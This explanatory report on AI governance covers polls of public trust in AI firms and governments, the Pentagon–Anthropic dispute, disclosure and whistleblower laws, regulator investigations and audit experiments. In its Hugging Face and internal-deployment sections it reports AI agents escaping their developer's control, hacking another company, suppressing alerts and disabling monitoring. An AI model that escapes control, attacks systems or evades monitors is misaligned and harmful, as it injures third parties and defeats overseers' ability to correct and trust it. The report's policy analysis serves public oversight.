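Fifteen briefs filed in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supported the government. The count gives some idea of how other informed people saw the case, but many of the fifteen came from groups with an interest in limiting the government's power over business, and people who agree with a policy may see less need to file a brief. The most telling brief came from employees of OpenAI and Google, who sided with a competitor whose exclusion could bring their employers more work, though they may also have worried that their companies would be next.

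This dispute involved one company and one administration, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Other suppliers may have negotiated restrictions quietly or accepted everything the Pentagon asked for, and neither would have led to a lawsuit. It also can't show whether a different president would have ended the contract without punishing the company, or whether Anthropic would have refused if the Pentagon had been its largest customer. It is also unclear whether the two restrictions would have protected anyone, because the Pentagon could use another company's model for whatever the contract prohibited.

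## Whom the public trusts

In autumn 2026, about three in four Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about four in ten trusted neither political party on AI. Large majorities still wanted somebody to oversee the technology, but whom they chose depended a good deal on how pollsters asked the question.

### Companies and politicians

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults published on 30 September, found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. Respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33%). Much of the public's concern therefore seems to be about whoever controls the technology.

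Gallup (2026) found that 27% of respondents had a lot or some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. "Businesses" could mean any bank or shop that uses a chatbot, so the poll doesn't directly measure trust in frontier developers.

Britons feel similarly. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five had an unfavourable view of the big AI companies. Tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

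The public also has little trust in politicians on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the Republicans and the Democrats. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. The Washington Times (2026) had already reported in March that voters in an NBC News poll didn't trust either party to deal with AI adequately, so the September result wasn't just a reaction to the industry's warnings that month.

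### Who should be in charge?

Those polls used different questions, so they can't show whether people trust companies more or less than politicians. Asking the same respondents to choose from one list gives a better comparison. On 25 February 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,976 American adults whom they trusted most on decisions about AI (*Flash Survey*, 2026). An independent scientific or ethics review board was chosen by 22%, more than any other group, while 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies and 25% weren't sure.

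Fox News got a different order in December 2025, when it asked voters who should regulate AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). The three government options together got 61%, so most voters preferred government regulation to self-regulation but disagreed about which part of government should do it.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), published in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI (IASEAI), reports a survey that also offered international options. In March and April 2025, the three researchers, who work at the research organisation RAND, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private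 partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and private firms and the US government got moderate support. People who cared most about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those who worried most about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

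Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as having no opinion. That may be right for many respondents, but somebody who has considered every option and distrusts them all would naturally give the same answer. The question was also about who should run the systems, although the study is about oversight, so a person who wanted companies to run AI and a government agency to regulate them had no way to say so.

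### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems with an experiment. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers varied these features independently, so if people chose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature made the proposals more attractive.

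People cared much more about what the rules were for than about who made them. Proposals that put safety first won roughly 56% of the time, against 44% for those that put innovation first. People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large, at roughly 51.5% against 48.5%.

The small average preferences also hide differences between countries:

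| Country | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Governments | National |
| Germany | Governments | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Governments | International |
| United States | Governments | No clear preference |

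Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private regulation where the state is less able to govern complex technology, and that people in the two leading AI powers see less reason to share control. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. Some respondents in China may also have been reluctant to reject government control in a survey.

Respondents' preferences also varied with the type of AI. They preferred governments to firms for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

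Americans seem to favour multinational bodies in the RAND study but not in Lundgren and Tallberg's. The RAND respondents were choosing who should run AI systems, while the others were choosing who should regulate them, and the studies were nine months apart. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so the RAND study alone is not enough to conclude that Americans want an international regulator.

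### Regulating, controlling and handling

Large majorities usually support regulating AI when the question doesn't specify who will do the regulating. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults in the spring, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Quinnipiac's result is more convincing because respondents had to consider a drawback, although a slowdown is a rather abstract drawback to someone who doesn't work in the industry.

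Support for regulation is less solid when the question names a regulator. In January 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports a more even split, with 44% trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% having little or no trust. Pew asked about the country, which may sound better than "the federal government". In YouGov's spring survey, 31% wanted Washington to stop states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were against this and 30% weren't sure. People can want rules and still doubt those who would write them, so these results are consistent with the 75% who want more regulation.

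Survey questions about control are often about competence. On 25 September 2026, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons about AI companies' ability to control their models and stop them being used to hack confidential data. Someone who thought the companies meant well could still have no confidence in their ability to do this. When the Associated Press and NORC asked about control as a goal, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, which doesn't mean they expect it to succeed.

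"Handling" is the vaguest of the three. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. They probably included people who wanted stricter rules, people who wanted looser ones and people who disapproved of most things he does. In YouGov (2026), a March poll for the *Economist*, 55% disapproved of his overall performance as president, so a good part of the 67% may have disapproved for reasons that have little to do with AI.

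On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans about company leaders without specifying what the leaders were being trusted to do. People trust somebody to do a particular thing, so one respondent might have been thinking about privacy, another about jobs and a third about the risk of losing control of AI. Although the question uses the word "trustworthy", the answers measure only how much respondents trust the leaders.

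### May a company restrict the military?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led several pollsters to ask about the same issue within weeks, which makes it easier to see how wording and party affect the answers. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports the *Economist* poll of 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March. Asked to choose, 44% favored letting AI companies restrict how the military uses their tools, 25% favored letting the military use AI "any way it wants", and 32% weren't sure.

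Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. When it offered a compromise between the company and the military as a third option, 23% took it, 42% said the company should decide and 17% sided with the military. It also described the actual dispute and named both Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The table compares that version with two others that didn't name anyone:

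| Survey | Choice offered | Company or government | Democrats for the company | Republicans for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | Companies may restrict their technology, or must give the military full access | 53% to 29% | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI any way it wants | 44% to 25% | 64% | 24% |
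| Change Research, 8–12 March | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% to 31% | 78% | 14% |

The gap between the parties was 15 points in the first survey, 40 in the second and 64 in the third. Both wording and events may have contributed to the increase. Two days after Morning Consult's survey, Trump publicly ordered the government to stop using Anthropic, and many people probably learned from this which side their party was on. But the YouGov and Change Research polls took place within the same week, so naming Hegseth probably widened the gap. Another possible reason is that Change Research surveyed registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other adults.

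Republicans' support for Hegseth didn't extend to everything he wanted to be free to do. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) polled 1,251 likely voters in the same month. 52% of Republicans, and 66% of all voters, opposed letting the government compel AI companies to provide their technology without restrictions for analysing citizens' personal data. In a survey for another advocacy group, ARI (2026), 62% of respondents said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track Americans' communications and movements. Advocacy groups choose questions that suit them, but it seems fairly clear that many people who took the Pentagon's side still disliked the surveillance that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

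The Morning Consult survey also shows that support for technology companies can depend on the stated alternative. In the survey, 67% of respondents agreed that these companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government disagrees. Only 53% chose the companies when the alternative was giving the military full access for national security. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a press release from the think tank that commissioned the survey, gives the higher figure first.

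Republicans' views also show why a single ranking of institutions by trust doesn't hold for every question. Gallup found that Republicans were the political group most willing to trust businesses with AI, but they were the least willing to let an AI company restrict the military.

### Trust and legitimacy

Measured trust is the share of people who expect a company or an official to behave well. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others should accept. Someone who loses a lawsuit may think the judge is a fool and still accept the ruling, because the judge had the authority to make it. Surveys can measure whether people accept an institution's authority, which researchers call perceived legitimacy. Whether the institution has that authority depends on laws, elections and fair procedures, so popularity alone doesn't give a company the right to govern.

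Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were no more or less likely than others to think AI needs regulation. The same was true of people who trusted technology firms. A government therefore can't assume that low public trust means people don't want it to regulate AI.

Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even technically sound oversight if they distrust the institution that provides it. In their study, 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten. Surveys are good evidence of public demand for oversight, especially when different pollsters find it with different questions.

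Trust surveys are poor evidence of whether anyone deserves trust. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, August 2026) reported a survey for CNBC that asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. The share who said they didn't was 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman. Their companies differ greatly in who can overrule the chief executive and how experts have graded their safety work, so it would be surprising if respondents who had weighed those differences distrusted all three men almost equally. Most were probably judging the men's public reputations or the industry as a whole.

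Research on governments' use of AI has similar findings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a Thai study in which trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government. In another study it covers, general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust, and people's existing attitudes were better predictors. If people judge a system mainly by what they already think of its owner, a rise in trust doesn't show that the system has become safer.

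Many respondents also know little about the events they are asked about. When Morning Consult asked about the Pentagon dispute, 56% had heard not much or nothing about it. Their answers still matter on questions of values, such as how much surveillance to allow, but are weak evidence on factual questions, such as whether Anthropic could have switched off Claude during a military operation.

### If people trust nobody

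One response to low trust in both companies and governments is to put outside checks on them, because a check doesn't require people to trust whoever is being checked. Respondents seem to want this, since 86% supported independent safety standards and an independent board was the most popular choice in Morning Consult's survey. Doing nothing would leave decisions with company leaders, in whom 74% of Americans have little or no trust.

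The opposing argument is that people also distrust those who would probably do the checking. If 63% of voters doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, giving it more power over AI may just replace one distrusted party with another. The industry could also capture a new regulator, as the airlines captured theirs. Because 86% of people want safety standards, politicians have a reason to pass weak ones quickly and claim credit. On this view, it would be better to rely on competition, customers and the courts until people know more about the technology and which rules would help.

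This argument is a good reason not to give one powerful regulator control of everything, but it is less persuasive against checks in general. Customers can't see whether a developer has skipped a safety test, and courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. People who would leave matters alone are therefore trusting the developers.

However, the 86% figure doesn't show that any particular check would be popular. Quinnipiac didn't specify who would set the standards, and support could fall once people learned it would be a federal agency, an industry body or an international organisation. Only 22% of respondents in Morning Consult's survey trusted an independent board most, so even experts would have to earn public confidence.

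How much confidence an overseer needs depends on its powers. An external auditor that can only inspect a company and publish the results does limited damage if it is biased or incompetent, since others can challenge its findings. An agency that can ban a model could do more damage if it is captured or makes a mistake, but it could also stop a dangerous release that an auditor could only warn about.

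## Evidence that companies and governments are forced to give

Most of the evidence about AI companies comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. Legislators can make it more reliable by punishing false statements, so that lying is riskier than it would be in a press release. Investigators can also demand emails, test results and minutes that staff wrote for one another. These records are usually better evidence than anything a company writes for a regulator, although staff who expect a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify) may stop writing things down.

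### Disclosure laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or their compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must give its reasons and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check what it removed.

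The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) finalized New York's RAISE Act and repeats much of the wording of California's law. New York also created an office that can write further reporting rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to give most of the evidence to officials. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act.

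| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
| What they give officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same, plus details of ownership | Technical documents and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports |
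| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, and the new office for ownership details | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

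The duty to comply with its own framework turns a developer's voluntary commitments into ones that a court can enforce. But the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully drop a promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February. A developer can also leave its more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

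The American fines are small. Suppose a false statement would be worth $50 million to a developer with $20 billion in revenue, and the chance of being caught is one in five. California's largest fine is $1 million, which adds an expected cost of $200,000, so lying would still be profitable. The EU's largest fine would be $600 million, and its expected cost of $120 million would exceed the gain. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that lied might also lose customers or face lawsuits from investors, which could deter it more than either state's fine.

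*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, defends the California approach as a way to collect evidence while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. Its contributors' careers also illustrate how few people have the expertise this takes. One co-author has since moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, another is the former Anthropic trustee who became an executive at the company, and one of the report's advisers now works for OpenAI.

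The federal government may try to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order favouring a single, light national AI policy, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that the order could lead the federal government to oppose New York's law. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

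### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials found that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly requires reports of incidents that injure or kill someone or that amount to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore hack another company without its developer having to report it. New York uses the same definition.

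California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older powers instead. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

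Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control over its experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A complaint gives one side's case, and his claim that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth before safety will need proof. The figure of 80 is more credible, because it describes what OpenAI told his own staff, and the company could easily disprove it if it were false. Its meaning is less clear, since losing control could cover anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

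Bonta says OpenAI has withheld the details that would settle this. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A subpoena produces little if the company resists and no judge has yet ordered it to comply. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

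### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported in mid-October that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The document demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). With both marketing materials and incident records, the FTC can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time.

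Outsiders may wait a long time for the results, because the FTC generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case. Its powers also centre on harm to consumers. A developer that ran a reckless experiment might have little to fear from the FTC if it never misled anyone about it and hurt no customers.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and design changes to its models. It had a legal reason to be frank, since investors can sue a company whose share prospectus leaves out a serious risk. This may also help explain why Anthropic stated in an investor filing, not in its newsroom, that it had met its threshold for automating AI research.

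### Models that only the developer uses

In California and New York, a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. If it uses a model only for its own work, it must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose an alternative schedule itself, while in New York the new office has to agree to it. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public-records laws.

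This is a large gap, because developers now use their most capable models to write code, generate training data and build the next model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. So far, the public has learned mostly what companies chose to reveal. OpenAI wrote that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic disclosed that staff used its Mythos model widely before its release, and published test results for the model. It also let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring, and he found several new weaknesses.

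Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer more specific questions: how much of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones, how long these models work without a person steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees have access. Unlike a general statement that staff use AI for coding, the answers would show how much damage a misbehaving model could do before anyone noticed.

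Companies have some good reasons to keep this information private. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift of computing power to internal work that a new model is coming, and speed up in response. A description of the monitoring could also help a model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, which would address most of these risks. Their argument that disclosure is in a developer's own interest because it uncovers problems early is less convincing, since a developer can look for problems without telling anyone. The developer with the worst answers also has the most reason to withhold them, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

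### What insiders can say

Employees who are free to speak can reveal things that no law requires a company to report. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's handling of AI, refused and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

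OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Within a week of Piper's report, it dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said he had not known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents containing the clause and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, though it had not tied them to earned shares. It said it would not enforce those agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

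Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal, so it is good evidence that he believed his warnings, though he could still have been mistaken. Outsiders should have learned little from the silence of other former employees before May 2024, because under the agreements many would have risked a fortune by speaking.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. SB 53 partly closes this gap by forbidding developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the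 person who made the report each month what they have done about it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who builds training systems can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, including a breach of the company's own framework. But neither law clearly protects the engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law or framework. SB 53 also does not protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, or one who reports a danger well below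 the catastrophic threshold, such as an agent that might cause $10 million of damage.

Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but this protection doesn't cover reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect workers across the industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, whether or not it is illegal. Employees would still have to judge which dangers are specific enough, and they could lose their careers if they judged wrongly.

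### Compelling a government

Governments are also forced to reveal things they would not have volunteered. Anthropic's lawsuit brought out the memo justifying the Pentagon's decision, which was dated three days after the Pentagon announced it. However, the executive can ask a court to let it withhold evidence as a state secret. The Supreme Court strengthened this power in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians who had died in a military plane crash. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment the Air Force had said it was protecting.

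Inspectors general work inside federal departments, can see most of their records and report to Congress. They don't need a leak or a lawsuit to get evidence, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice and reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled this unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who investigated the Pentagon's use of AI would therefore have to worry about being dismissed, as would the heads of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

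Anyone can request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold classified material, trade secrets and much of their internal advice. These exemptions could cover most of what the public would want to know about military AI. The Act doesn't apply to the records of Congress or private companies.

### The NSA's phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) was subject to nearly all these checks when it collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered large phone companies to hand over the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls. The law allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court, which heard only from the government, secretly accepted that almost everyone's records could qualify.

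The court also relied on the NSA to report its own mistakes. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the agency had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. He wrote that a central privacy safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The public did not see his order for four years.

Congress also failed to get a true answer in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. Clapper later apologised, and prosecutors never charged him. Lying to Congress is a crime, but the threat of punishment does little to deter it when the people who know the truth can't reveal it.

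The courts had a similar problem. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another NSA programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had monitored them. That June, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken. One of them named the American Civil Liberties Union's phone company, so the ACLU could now sue over the phone programme. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what the law allowed. A federal privacy board had also studied it and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

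Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. It also required the government to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions, at least in summary, and told the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important new cases. These changes directly address the secret legal interpretation and the one-sided hearings. They do less to stop an agency from misdescribing its own conduct, because the court still gets most of its facts from the government. The privacy board was also weakened in January 2025, when Trump dismissed three of its members and left it without a quorum.

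Snowden took far more than the documents about phone records, including material about spying on other countries, and he still faces criminal charges. Even if he was wrong to leak much of it, the official channels had failed to tell the public about the phone programme for seven years.

The Pentagon has insisted on "all lawful uses" of AI, but for years the executive branch and a secret court regarded bulk collection as lawful. A supplier with an "all lawful uses" clause would have had no contractual reason to object to it. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report either, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

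### Investigators with motives of their own

An investigating agency may also be acting politically. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to attract disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC demanded testimony from its executives on the day the company began pitching its shares. Judge Lin had already found that other parts of the same administration had punished the company for its speech. The FTC also became less independent when Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That August, a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation. Bonta also has political interests, since he is an elected Democrat and regulating AI is popular.

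A political motive doesn't make a genuine email false, but it can affect whom an agency investigates and which documents it releases, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose two developers have each had ten serious incidents. If investigators search one and find eight of its incidents, while the other voluntarily discloses two, the first will look four times as dangerous.

Party politics seems unlikely to fully explain this case. A Republican-led federal agency and a Democratic state official have both demanded records from OpenAI about safety incidents, and the FTC's spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. Judges can also narrow or block excessive demands. It would be more worrying if the FTC completed its inquiry into Anthropic but quietly dropped its inquiry into a company on better terms with the White House.

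Investigations can also discourage developers from being open about problems they find. Anthropic searched its own test transcripts and reported what it found. Boone notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta then used this report in his lawsuit. A developer that had looked less carefully might have attracted less attention. Laws that require every large developer to report the same things reduce the advantage of looking less carefully. They also give officials less choice over whom to question, although an attorney general still decides whom to sue.

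## Audits: experiments on auditors and the plans for AI companies

Auditors come on a schedule, so they may find a problem before it does harm, while investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong. Auditors can also ask every company the same questions. But a company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Economists have measured how much difference this makes, though in factories and local governments rather than AI companies.

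### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

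Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
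- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, measured the pollution again after a random 20% of visits, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

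Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but when the colleges measured the dust, only 41% were. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

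These results also put an upper limit on how reliable a clean report was. Under the old system, auditors reported 85% of readings as within the limit, but only about 56% were, so a reading that an auditor called legal had at most a 66% chance of being legal. Under the new system, auditors reported 67% as within the limit and about 62% were, which raises that maximum to 92%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme. Anyone designing audits for AI companies should probably worry less about auditors' character and more about what happens to auditors who report problems.

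About six months after the last audits, pollution was lower in the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and their pollution hardly changed.

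The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change mattered. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Audited mayors in Brazil

Maskin and Tirole's model implies that elections work better when an independent evaluator reports on officials before the vote. Brazil offers a good test, because its federal government has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which towns to audit. In each town, a team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two checking how federal money was spent. Their report goes to prosecutors, a federal court of accounts and the local legislature, and the government publishes a summary.

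In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan studied 373 towns whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004. The lottery had sent auditors to 205 of them before the election and to 168 afterwards, so voters in the second group voted without a report. On average, an audit before the election made no clear difference to whether the mayor won. This average combines opposite effects, because some mayors turned out to be less corrupt than voters had assumed and others more corrupt. Publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points where auditors found two cases of corruption, and by almost 14 where they found three.

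Local radio made the effects larger. In towns with one station, the mayor's chance of reelection fell by 11 points if the audit found two cases of corruption and rose by 17 points if it found none, so honest mayors also gained from being audited. These estimates are fairly imprecise. The 7-point figure comes from an analysis that leaves out eleven towns with more than five cases, and it is only marginally statistically significant.

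*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) later tested whether audits reduce corruption itself. Because the lottery picked some towns more than once, the study could compare towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns. Past audits also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. According to the paper's model, fear of legal action explains 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections explain much less. Mayors also learned from audits nearby. Where there were local media, an audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%.

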